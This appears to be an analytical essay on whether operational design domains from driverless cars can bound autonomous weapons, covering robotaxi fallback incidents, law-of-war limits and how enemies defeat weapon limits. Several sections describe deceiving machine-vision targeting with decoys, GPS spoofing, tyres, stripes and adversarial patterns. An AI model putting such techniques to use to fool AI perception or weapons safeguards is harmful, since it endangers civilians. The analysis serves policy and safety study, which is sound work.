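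Reserving fuel for the return flight can greatly reduce the time a munition has to search. Suppose a munition can fly at 100 km/h for up to 90 minutes and searches an area 50 km away. The flight there takes 30 minutes, which leaves an hour to search, or only 30 minutes if the munition must keep enough fuel to come back. An army short of munitions will be tempted to drop the fuel reserve, or to set the domain's limits so loosely that the fallback rarely starts.

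A fallback also shouldn't depend on the part that has failed. SAE International describes a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach a minimal risk condition. A munition that can no longer determine its position can't reliably navigate home or to an empty field. Self-destruction may be the only option left, and the munition may not be able to detect whether it is above a wood or a village.

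A ship's defensive gun can easily stop firing, but this could get the crew killed. Suppose a missile would kill 30 sailors, and mistakenly firing at a friendly aircraft would kill its crew of two. If the only aim were to minimize expected deaths, holding fire would be better only when the chance that an unidentified object is a missile is below 2 in 32, or about 6%. If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, holding fire would be better whenever that chance is below about 91%.

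No single default is safest for a ship's gun in every situation. If its radar degrades in a busy air corridor, the gun might switch itself off. During a missile attack, it would be better for the gun to warn the crew at once and shrink its domain, for example by firing only at very fast objects on a direct path to the ship.

### The car that pulled over

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was carrying out its fallback. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that followed, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds from the moment the car hit her:

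| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman, already hit by another car, entered the robotaxi's lane. Braking at once would have avoided her. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software recorded a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped on top of her. |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw that it was already moving. |
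| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggered a degraded mode, and it began to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side collision, but not when a person is under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent blamed errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, so the fallback injured someone even though the parts worked as Cruise had built them.

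Missing sensors explain less of this than Cummings suggests. The car had no sensors underneath, but Koopman notes that a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped because of a much cruder measurement, the wheel slip caused by her body. Without that measurement, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

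According to the NHTSA (2023) notice on Cruise's recall of 950 units of its driving software, moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. But staying still isn't always right, for instance on a railway crossing or beside a fire. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites research by Lee and colleagues, who found that when and how a car stops after a fault both affect safety.

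Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds, so a short wait could have kept the car from dragging the woman. Munition designers have a harder choice, because a munition that waits five seconds in a dive may hit the ground.

A munition that destroys itself also destroys its records unless it has transmitted them first. Records mattered after a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video for the officials, but poor internet connections probably spoiled it in three meetings, and staff did not point out the dragging in those briefings. California suspended the company's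 driverless permit three weeks later. Investigators could still establish what had happened because the car survived with its records.

### Many taxis stopping at once

A fallback that is harmless for one vehicle can cause problems when a whole fleet uses it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that proceeding is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But by about five in the afternoon, requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions.

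Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. It cautioned that these stops included ordinary traffic delays and that the cars resolved over 96% of them by driving on. The city's account shows how much harm a few stopped cars can do. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire. One emergency worker spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

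Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for help. But on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, after what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers waited for hours. No injuries were reported, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other drivers had hit from behind. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

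Waiting also uses energy. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock in July 2026 until their batteries died, and then blocked traffic. A munition that circles while it waits can also run out of fuel, and it then comes down wherever it is.

Munitions in a group often share software, maps and satellite signals, so a single fault can push all of them out of their domain. Twenty might head for one landing strip at the same moment, or destroy themselves over one village. Reviewers who test only one munition before approving a fallback would miss this. Designers would need to give the munitions separate places to come down and make sure operators could handle all their requests at once.

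### Can a weapon always stop or ask?

The Pentagon requires a weapon that can't stay within its bounds to stop or ask an operator. Whether it can do either safely depends on the weapon and the moment.

| Weapon and moment | Can it stop? | Can it ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition circling with a working link | Yes, while its fuel lasts | Yes |
| The same munition without a link | Yes, by returning, coming down or destroying itself | No |
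| Sensor-fuzed submunition falling towards vehicles | Yes, by destroying itself | No |
| Missile about a second from impact | Hardly | No |
| Ship's gun during a missile attack | Yes, but the ship loses its protection | For a few seconds at most |
| Naval mine | Yes, by disarming itself | Rarely |

The missile is the clearest counterexample. Suppose it flies at 300 metres a second and can accelerate sideways at five times gravity. Moving its point of impact by 50 metres takes about 1.4 seconds, and it travels about 430 metres in that time. If a bus appears beside the target when the missile is closer than that, the missile cannot steer 50 metres clear. Its designers might let it disarm the warhead, but its body would still strike at high speed.

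A defender of the directive could answer that a weapon can nearly always end an engagement somehow, even if only by disarming itself. That is a reasonable reading of the wording, but "stop" then guarantees much less than it does for a car. Such a response also helps only if the weapon detects the problem, and a munition that mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier does not.

Before approving a weapon, reviewers could ask its designers what detects a breach of each limit on its use, what the weapon then does, and how long that takes. If a loitering munition has a time limit, a clock might detect the breach, and the munition might then take five minutes to fly to an empty field. If the limit is that no civilians may be inside a target building, the designers may have no way to detect a breach, and the commander would have to determine before launch whether civilians are inside.

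## What happens when an enemy tries to defeat the bounds?

An enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then creates them. Fog may hide a lorry from a car's cameras, but road conditions don't change in order to make a car fail, so engineers can count the foggy days on a motorway and expect a similar number next year. They can't use past counts to predict how many dummy tanks a weapon will meet, because an army makes more of them if they work and tries something else if they don't.

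An enemy can also exploit the weapon's fallback. Pulling over is usually the right response for a robotaxi that has left its operational design domain, but when a munition breaks off an attack for the same reason, the enemy gets what it wanted. The enemy can therefore use any limit that makes the weapon stop, and a commander who keeps losing targets this way will want looser limits.

Deception can make a weapon miss a real target or attack the wrong thing. A miss is mainly a problem for the army that launched the weapon, but attacking the wrong thing can kill civilians, even if the enemy only wanted to protect a tank.

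### How an enemy works against each limit

The simplest way to beat a time limit is to wait. If tank crews learn that a munition searches for only 30 minutes, they can stay under cover until it has gone. The limit still protects civilians, and the crews can't fight while they hide.

An army can lose very little by hiding, though. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces for 78 days because of their campaign against Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, draws on the 28 combat missions he flew there in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft. He explains that the Serbs could hide their tanks because NATO had no ground troops in Kosovo. They used rifles and stolen cars to keep forcing people from their homes.

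An enemy can beat an area limit by leaving the area. At 40 km/h, a tank at the center of a 6 km by 5 km box can cross the nearest edge in under four minutes. The limit then prevents the munition from attacking, although the tank is as lawful a target as before.

False position signals are more dangerous because they can move the attack somewhere else. Satellite navigation signals are very faint when they reach a receiver, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually detects the loss of signal, and the munition can shrink its permitted box or leave. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, and if that position is wrong by three kilometres, the permitted box moves by three kilometres, perhaps onto a village, without the software detecting a breach.

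Designers can check the satellite position against other instruments or stored images of the ground, and treat a disagreement as a domain exit. This is worth doing because electronic interference is already routine. AP's *Operation False Target* analysed several months of Ukrainian military briefings and found that most Russian drones crashed, fell to air defences or went off course because of jamming.

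An enemy can also choose to move in weather and light that hinder identification. Haun recounts that Serbian forces moved at night or under cloud, when pilots struggled to identify them. An enemy can use decoys to exhaust a limit on the number of engagements. If a commander allows three attacks, three dummy tanks can draw them all.

The limit on civilian presence does the most harm when an enemy exploits it. NATO's rules put civilian vehicles off limits, so Serbian troops seized some and drove them from village to village. A pilot who suspected that a car carried troops still couldn't attack it without risking the lives of civilians in nearby cars. If one side won't strike near civilians, its enemy also has a reason to park tanks among them, even though the law of war forbids it.

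An enemy can also deceive the people who set the limits. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. If a false message leads a commander to set the wrong search area, the weapon can search the wrong place while obeying every limit.

### What decoys achieved in Kosovo

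Serbian forces set out dummies across Kosovo. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, describes fake weapons made of logs and wheels, and a fake bridge that pilots "destroyed" many times. After the war, NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and on self-propelled guns, which look like tanks. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the results:

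| What NATO concluded | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Investigators found a wreck | 26 |
| Other evidence supported a hit | 67 |
| Another report had already covered the hit | 19 |
| The target was a decoy | 9 |
| Nobody could confirm what happened | 60 |

Confirmed decoys account for 5% of the reports. If NATO was right about the other categories and all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 38%. The true figure is probably well below that, because some of those strikes may have missed.

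Other counts of destroyed tanks were much lower than NATO's 93. The Serbian commander admitted to 13, and *Newsweek* reported 14. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), published by an association that supports the US Air Force, replies that the 14 were only the wrecked tanks the Serbs left behind. Investigators also found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, which brings the total to NATO's 26. The dispute is over the other 67, which NATO thinks the Serbs towed away or repaired.

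Haun doesn't think the pilots were naive. From medium altitude they often couldn't tell a dummy from a tank, so they attacked both. A target that vanished when hit was probably a dummy. This made sense while they had plenty of bombs and few targets. The same policy would be much riskier for an autonomous weapon over farmland, where tractors with people in them also resemble tanks.

Haun also describes a mistake that involved no decoy. On 12 May 1999 he bombed a long metal barn because muddy tracks led to it from freshly dug earthworks and intelligence had reported tanks in the village. The clues were all genuine, but the tanks had left the day before. The farmer and his wife had moved their tractor, car and 60 sheep into the barn, and they ran from the attached house as it burned. Haun concludes that no target is really fixed, since a building's use can change overnight. A weapon that inferred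 tanks were present from tracks and buildings would make the same mistake.

### Dummies, tyres and stripes in Ukraine

In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of Western rocket launchers, including the American HIMARS. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official, speaking anonymously, said the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. Ukraine had an interest in advertising the trick, but Russian claims lend the official's account some support. An American diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

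These missiles flew to positions that a reconnaissance system had reported, so the case doesn't show that autonomous weapons are easier to fool than people. But software makes a successful trick easier to repeat. A gunner who wastes a shell on a wooden launcher can warn other gunners, whereas a thousand munitions with the same software will make the same mistake until somebody updates them.

Russia has also tried to disguise real targets. It laid tyres over bombers' wings and painted aircraft silhouettes on the ground beside them. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. She didn't say whether the tyres had saved any bombers. The War Zone's earlier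 article, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, called their effectiveness unknown.

Moore was more concerned about speed. An army might take six months to retrain its software to recognise a plane covered in tyres, and the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. Haun found that in Kosovo the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. Substantial retraining can also trigger another senior review under the Pentagon's directive, which protects against a badly retrained weapon but gives the enemy more time to exploit the old version.

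Decoys were still spreading in late 2026. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable weapons to lure Ukrainian drones. Russian troops also leave dummies in plain view near real weapons they have hidden much better, according to Defense Express's *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*.

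Some of these measures specifically target image recognition. UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) describes fake firing positions with mannequins, meant to distract machine-vision drones. Radio Svoboda's *Камуфляж «зебри»* covers Russian vehicles with zebra stripes and quotes the view that a drone will be less effective against a pattern missing from its database. Armies presumably keep making dummies because some get attacked, but that is weak evidence of how often drones mistake them for real targets.

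### The Marines who hid in a box

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed a system to detect people approaching a squad. Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach and touch it without being detected.

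All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The failure would have been hard to prevent with a written domain. The Marines were approaching on foot, which is what DARPA wanted the system to detect, and the test conditions would probably have fallen within a list of permitted terrain, weather and light. Few engineers would think to specify that people must be walking upright. Scharre cautions that the test does not show what AI could do by 2023, and newer systems have been trained on far more kinds of human movement. His broader point, that people will keep inventing new ways to move, applies to those systems too.

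Attacks that work on one system can fail on another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested known attacks on commercial systems that read traffic signs. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than tests on academic models had suggested.

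One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it. An attacker hiding a sign has to fool the camera throughout the car's approach, but an attacker using a fake sign may need to fool it only once. If a munition had a similar memory, it would be harder to hide a tank from it but easier to lure it with a dummy.

### Ruses, perfidy and false surrender

The law of war allows much deception. Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so inflatable tanks and fake radio calls are lawful. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects somebody, with the intent to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian can be perfidy.

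A dummy tank exploits the enemy's wish to destroy tanks, whereas a false white flag exploits the enemy's respect for the law, and each time it works, soldiers have less reason to trust the next flag.

The law forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered. If designers train a munition to turn away from anyone with raised hands, an enemy fighter who learns this can use the gesture to send away every munition with that software. A human soldier could order him to lie down, search him and take him prisoner. The munition can't, and once it has flown on, he can pick up his rifle again. He would lose his legal protection by doing so, but the munition would no longer be there to attack him.

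The ban on perfidy might not deter an enemy from faking surrender to a munition. If he raised his hands only to make it pass by, and then harmed nobody, he may not have met the Protocol's definition. Lawyers could also disagree about whether anyone can betray the "confidence" of a machine, although the commander who relied on the machine was deceived. If false surrenders became common, commanders would be tempted to switch off the munition's recognition of surrender, and people who genuinely surrendered would die. The Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would avoid much of this problem, but not all of it, because the crew of a targeted tank can also surrender.

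Software makes another kind of disguise possible. Suppose a pattern painted on a tank causes a classifier to label it as an ambulance, while any person can see that it is a tank. Painting a red cross on the tank would be unlawful. The pattern has the same effect on the classifier as the red cross but looks like ordinary camouflage, and the Protocol does not settle how to treat it.

### Should an army publish a weapon's domain?

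Waymo can publish a map of its service area because fog and roadworks don't change in response to it. If an army published the domain of the hypothetical tank-hunting munition, regulators, allies and the public could check whether its limits were sensible. But the enemy would also learn to wait 30 minutes, move at sunrise and sunset, and cool its engines to avoid attack.

Keeping everything secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't tell whether a weapon has tight limits or none, and people who live near the fighting can't learn what might make it attack them. Secrecy may not last either. Ukrainian officials say Ukraine learned from an unencrypted computer what the drones in Zaporizhzhia could attack, while the Russian public had no such list.

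An army could publish the outer limits of the domain and keep the mission limits secret. It might announce that a munition never searches for more than an hour, while each commander chooses a shorter time. The enemy would then have to hide for the full hour to be safe, and outsiders could hold the army to that limit. States have accepted this kind of disclosure before. The 30-day self-destruction limit for scattered anti-personnel mines is public, and an enemy can wait it out.

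Target profiles are harder to disclose because the details that would let an outsider judge how likely a weapon is to mistake a tractor for a tank would also help the enemy disguise a tank. Cleared inspectors could examine the profiles in private. The Department of Defense already requires the technology in its autonomous weapons to be transparent to "relevant personnel" and auditable by them. That makes internal checks possible, but the public has to trust the people who carry them out.

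### Is AI a product of peace?

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives a more general reason to expect trouble. He argues that current AI automates prediction, meaning it fills in missing information from stored data, as when software labels an object in an image. Prediction is useful only when people have good data and can agree on what to do with the result. Companies get both from stable institutions, such as shared technical standards and enforceable contracts.

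War undermines both because enemies hide and lie, the situation keeps changing, and people on the same side disagree about their aims. Lindsay expects armies facing AI to corrupt its data and to move the fighting to places and kinds of target it wasn't trained for. He fears some will do this by harming civilians in new ways.

The computer scientist David Parnas raised an early version of this problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. He objected that software to control such weapons has to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and that the enemy can change both on the day of battle. Programmers had made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs.

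Schraagen uses the argument to explain why drones that pass peacetime tests may fail in war. He quotes Lindsay's remark that AI is "an economic product of peace". He also compares military AI with self-driving cars, which had disappointed investors by 2022 and which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona.

The comparison is dated because Waymo's driverless taxis now operate even in snowy Denver. But Waymo's success fits Lindsay's explanation quite well, since the company could map a city, drive the same streets for years, and rely on most other drivers to follow the same traffic rules the next day.

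Lindsay's argument is limited as a forecast because parts of a war can be stable. He accepts that armies already use loitering munitions and other automated weapons, and he attributes their success to their use on narrow, stable problems. The war in Ukraine has lasted nearly five years, and where the front barely moves, drone makers can collect video of the same fields and vehicles for months. His reasoning therefore suggests that autonomous weapons will be least reliable at the start of a war or during a surprise offensive, when commanders may need them most.

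### Cars have attackers too

Car engineers also have some experience of people who deliberately look for weaknesses. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis across the city by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Researchers have made small changes to speed-limit signs that caused some cars to misread them.

Most of these attackers, however, are pranksters, protesters or researchers who risk arrest, gain little, and can usually do no more than stop a car. An army has a budget for deception, practises it every day, and may lose soldiers if the deception fails. A car's owner can also tolerate an occasional stop, whereas a weapon that anyone can stop with the equivalent of a traffic cone is useless.

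Engineers can account for enemy countermeasures when they define a weapon's domain, just as they account for rain. The hypothetical munition's domain excludes false GPS signals, so a commander knows not to launch it where the enemy transmits them. The Department of Defense requires testing to show that weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and it wants the weapons' AI to withstand spoofing.

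The Marines' exercise is a good argument for this kind of testing because it exposed a serious weakness in a day, before anyone relied on the system. The engineers could then add somersaults and cardboard boxes to the training data. But the eight Marines tried only a few ideas, and an enemy could still use tricks they didn't think of. The commander also needs some way to learn that an enemy is using a new trick, because the munition may not detect it.

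### Features an enemy can't give up

A weapon is harder to fool if its target profile depends on something the enemy needs, rather than on paint or shape, which are easy to change. The Harpy munition homes in on radar emissions, so a crew can escape it by switching off their radar. But they then can't use the radar to detect aircraft, which may be all the attackers wanted.

Bounds hold up even better in missile defence at sea. A missile has to match the Phalanx gun's settings, because it will miss the ship if it slows down or turns away for long. The open sea also gives it nothing to hide behind. This makes disguise difficult, so the gun's domain can be simple and still hard to escape.

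An enemy can still use decoys that fly towards a defender just as a missile would. Russia sends unarmed drones among armed ones to wear down Ukraine's air defences. AP reports that one type carries a camera and transmits the defences' location in its last moments. A ship's crew may have to shoot at every such decoy. Over open water this mostly wastes ammunition, as long as no friendly aircraft or airliners nearby fit the same profile.

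## What changes when harm is the purpose?

A loitering munition that destroys an enemy tank and kills the crew has worked as intended, whereas something has gone wrong when a driverless taxi injures someone. Before a weapon's makers can promise that it will operate safely inside its operational design domain, someone has to decide what "safely" means for a weapon.

A weapon could avoid all harm by never attacking, so its safety has to be defined some other way. One option is to define it as making no false engagements, which means the weapon attacks only what its users intend. That standard differs from the law of war, because a weapon can do exactly what its users intend and still break the law, and some mistaken attacks are lawful.

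| Attack | Did the users intend it? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy tank in an empty field | Yes | Normally |
| An enemy tank beside a full block of flats | Yes | Only with feasible precautions, and if the expected civilian harm is not excessive |
| A petrol station that only civilians use | Yes | No |
| A tractor that the software takes for a tank | No | It depends on what the commander could have foreseen and prevented |

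The second row has no counterpart in driving. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, notes that soldiers may attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, provided they minimise the harm and it is proportionate. Road regulators also accept that some cars will kill people, but they do not allow a taxi company to knowingly run over a pedestrian because the passenger's trip is important enough.

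### Inside the domain but outside the law

The legal case against relying on a domain has three steps:

1. A domain lists conditions that people or machines can measure.
2. Distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on judgements about a target's status, the advantage an attack will bring and the surrounding circumstances.
3. A weapon can therefore meet every condition in its domain and still carry out an unlawful attack.

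An engineer could try to get around the first step by adding "the attack is proportionate" to the domain's list of conditions. But the weapon could not check that condition, and for the commander it would only repeat the law. A domain is useful because it replaces general duties with specific limits, such as a number of minutes or kilometres.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defends the second step. One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants the weapons for himself, but loses it during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. States disagree even about white flags, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a request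 to talk.

Proportionality also requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage, which can change while everything near the target stays the same. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage an hour before enemy tanks cross it and very little an hour afterwards.

The precautions the law requires depend partly on what else the attacker could have done. The ICRC argues that if a commander could feasibly have used a weapon that let a person intervene before the strike, the law may require that weapon instead. A description of the conditions around a munition is therefore not enough to show whether an attack was lawful. Two armies could launch the same munition at the same target in the same weather, and only the army with no better option would have acted lawfully.

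*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics exaggerate how much judgement the law requires. In a war between regular armies, telling a tank or a fighter jet from a civilian object is mostly object recognition. A soldier who wants to surrender must show it clearly, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and software can recognise that. Attackers are also judged on the information reasonably available to them, so a helicopter crew isn't required to notice a wounded man whom an infantryman in the man's trench would see.

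This weakens the second step for distinction, at least where the targets are tanks. It weakens that step much less for the other two rules, because recognising a tank doesn't settle whether to attack it beside a block of flats. An army also can't excuse a mistake by citing how little its munition could detect if it had a better weapon available.

Suppose the hypothetical tank-hunting munition finds a real enemy tank in daylight, inside its search area, with no civilians nearby. The crew has just surrendered by radio to the nearest opposing unit and is waiting inside the tank. Every condition of the munition's operational design domain is met, but an attack would kill people whom the law protects. Conversely, if the munition destroys a fighting tank in the minute after its 30-minute search limit expires, it has left its domain but may have broken no law.

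Cars have a milder version of this problem, since a car inside its domain can still jump a red light. But engineers can program a car to stop at red lights, and the rule is the same at every junction.

### Judging the attack before launch

A defender of operational design domains can accept all of this and answer that the commander makes the legal judgement before launch, so the weapon doesn't have to. The commander sets mission limits narrow enough for that judgement to remain right until the weapon strikes.

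Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the clearest version of this reply. They argue that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers can be lawful where there are no civilians, such as around a tank formation in a remote desert or on the high seas far from shipping routes. They compare it with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which it could lawfully have used against troops in open desert but not against cities. Such an autonomous weapon would need a limit on area and, they add, arguably one on time, since few places stay free of civilians indefinitely.

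Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, reaches a similar position from a different starting point in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019). He thinks "meaningful human control", a phrase popular with diplomats, is useless until somebody defines it. He proposes testing a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are already standard entries in an operational design domain.

The ICRC accepts that commanders can judge attacks in advance, but requires the commander to be satisfied, at the moment of activation, that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Even one foreseeable unlawful strike, such as on a school bus that crosses the area at three o'clock, means the attack fails this test. Tighter limits can remove such exceptions.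 For example, the commander could end the weapon's search at half past two, before the bus arrives.

The faster a target's status can change, the tighter the limits must be. A warship is a military object all day, and a submarine's sound and shape are hard to confuse with a merchant ship's. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such targets with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A judgement that the bus is a lawful target holds only until the soldiers get off. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by falling unconscious or surrendering, so a judgement made at launch may be out of date before the munition reaches him.

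The two sides disagree most sharply about weapons that civilian vehicles might trigger. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* considers an anti-tank weapon that may mistakenly attack civilian construction vehicles in the area. The article treats this as a risk to weigh, so the attack could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available and the danger to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to use a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, and the law forbids such attacks however valuable the tanks are.

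The dispute matters most when the limits on time, area and target type are loose. If the hypothetical munition searched busy farmland for 30 minutes, the ICRC's reading would forbid the attack outright, while under the other reading the answer would depend on the military value of the tanks. With tight limits, false matches would be so rare that both sides could probably accept the attack, but a hard-pressed army will want loose ones.

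Setting good limits does not fulfil all of a commander's duties. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, so the ICRC maintains that instructions given beforehand are not enough by themselves. Even without a video link, a commander may hear from a scout that refugees are entering the area, and would then need some way to act on the news.

An operational design domain can work for an attack on a tank formation in an empty desert, but only because a commander has assessed that particular desert on that day. The domain makes the commander's judgement last longer but can't supply it, because engineers finish writing the domain before anyone knows where the war will be.

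Schmitt also wrote in 2013 that no country was considering weapons that would hunt people or objects without limits, such as on the area or the kind of target. The drones near Bakhmut were reportedly limited only by area.

### Killing people by target profile

Even if a weapon killed only enemy soldiers who were lawful targets, many people would object because nobody would have decided to kill those particular soldiers. Engineers would have trained the weapon to recognize a pattern, and an officer would have launched it to kill whoever matched that pattern.

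Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. Russell (2022) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who calls machines with the power to decide to kill "morally repugnant". He also cites two less likely critics. Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms maker BAE Systems, called delegating decisions to kill "fundamentally wrong". Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human lives.

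In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that autonomous weapons could save lives. He writes that software doesn't feel rage or need sleep, and can watch from an uncrewed aircraft until the target is confirmed. He recalls using inert bombs, which contain no explosive, against air defences that Iraq had placed beside protected sites. That is good evidence for accuracy, but it doesn't show that a machine should choose the targets. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because they "can select targets", but a naval mine also selects targets and will sink a ferry that matches its settings.

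If Deptula is right about casualties, he has answered people who object to the results, but not those who think that killing a person should always be another person's decision. Older weapons are a problem for this second group, because a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider the soldiers in it one by one either. They can reply that the gunner at least chooses the trench and the moment, but an officer who sends a munition to one trench for two minutes has chosen almost as much. Their objection is therefore more persuasive when the munition searches a wider area or for longer.

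Some rules on weapons already protect people more than objects. Besides the Mine Ban Treaty, states have agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC cites these rules as precedents for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They show that states can agree to treat people and objects differently. But states adopted them because of indiscriminate effects and unnecessary suffering, so they aren't evidence that states share the moral objection.

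The objection does not apply to weapons that attack only missiles or unoccupied equipment. A Phalanx gun that works properly destroys a missile without killing anyone. Russell leaves missile defences out of his campaign for this reason, describing them as autonomous but not lethal.

Tanks fall in between, because the target profile describes a vehicle but there are people inside. The ICRC's proposals would still allow the attack. One defence is that the crew are operating a weapon, a fact anyone can recognise without classifying them as individuals. Someone who believes no machine should choose who dies will find that unconvincing, and would have to limit autonomous weapons to targets with nobody aboard.

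### Who bears the risk?

Driverless taxis also endanger people who never asked for them. But a pedestrian in San Francisco can ride in one too. State regulators decide where the taxis may operate, and they suspended Cruise's driverless permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The city's transport agency can complain to those regulators, and an injured person can sue.

Civilians in a war zone can't attend a hearing on whether an enemy munition should search their valley for five minutes or an hour, and they have no other say in the limit. The army that sets the limit also benefits from a looser one.

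Victims of autonomous weapons are also unlikely to receive compensation. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof points out that war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly destroys a hospital, the person who launched it will therefore usually have committed no crime. Unless a state chooses to pay the victims, they bear the loss themselves. Crootof would make states strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so they would have to pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

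The contrast with roads is weaker for civilians whose own army is defending them. A family in Kyiv benefits when a gun shoots down an incoming drone, and may gladly accept the risk of falling debris. The contrast is strongest for people under occupation or on the enemy's side of the front. A car's domain can reflect a bargain between a company and the public, but for these people a weapon's domain is only a restriction the attacker has accepted, and they have no say in how tight it is.

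### Is a lethal drone easier to build than a self-driving car?

Russell thinks an autonomous weapon can be less reliable than a self-driving car. He writes that the car cannot make any mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army because it can send three. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he said that 90% reliability would be enough for a small killer drone and that "even 50 percent would be fine".

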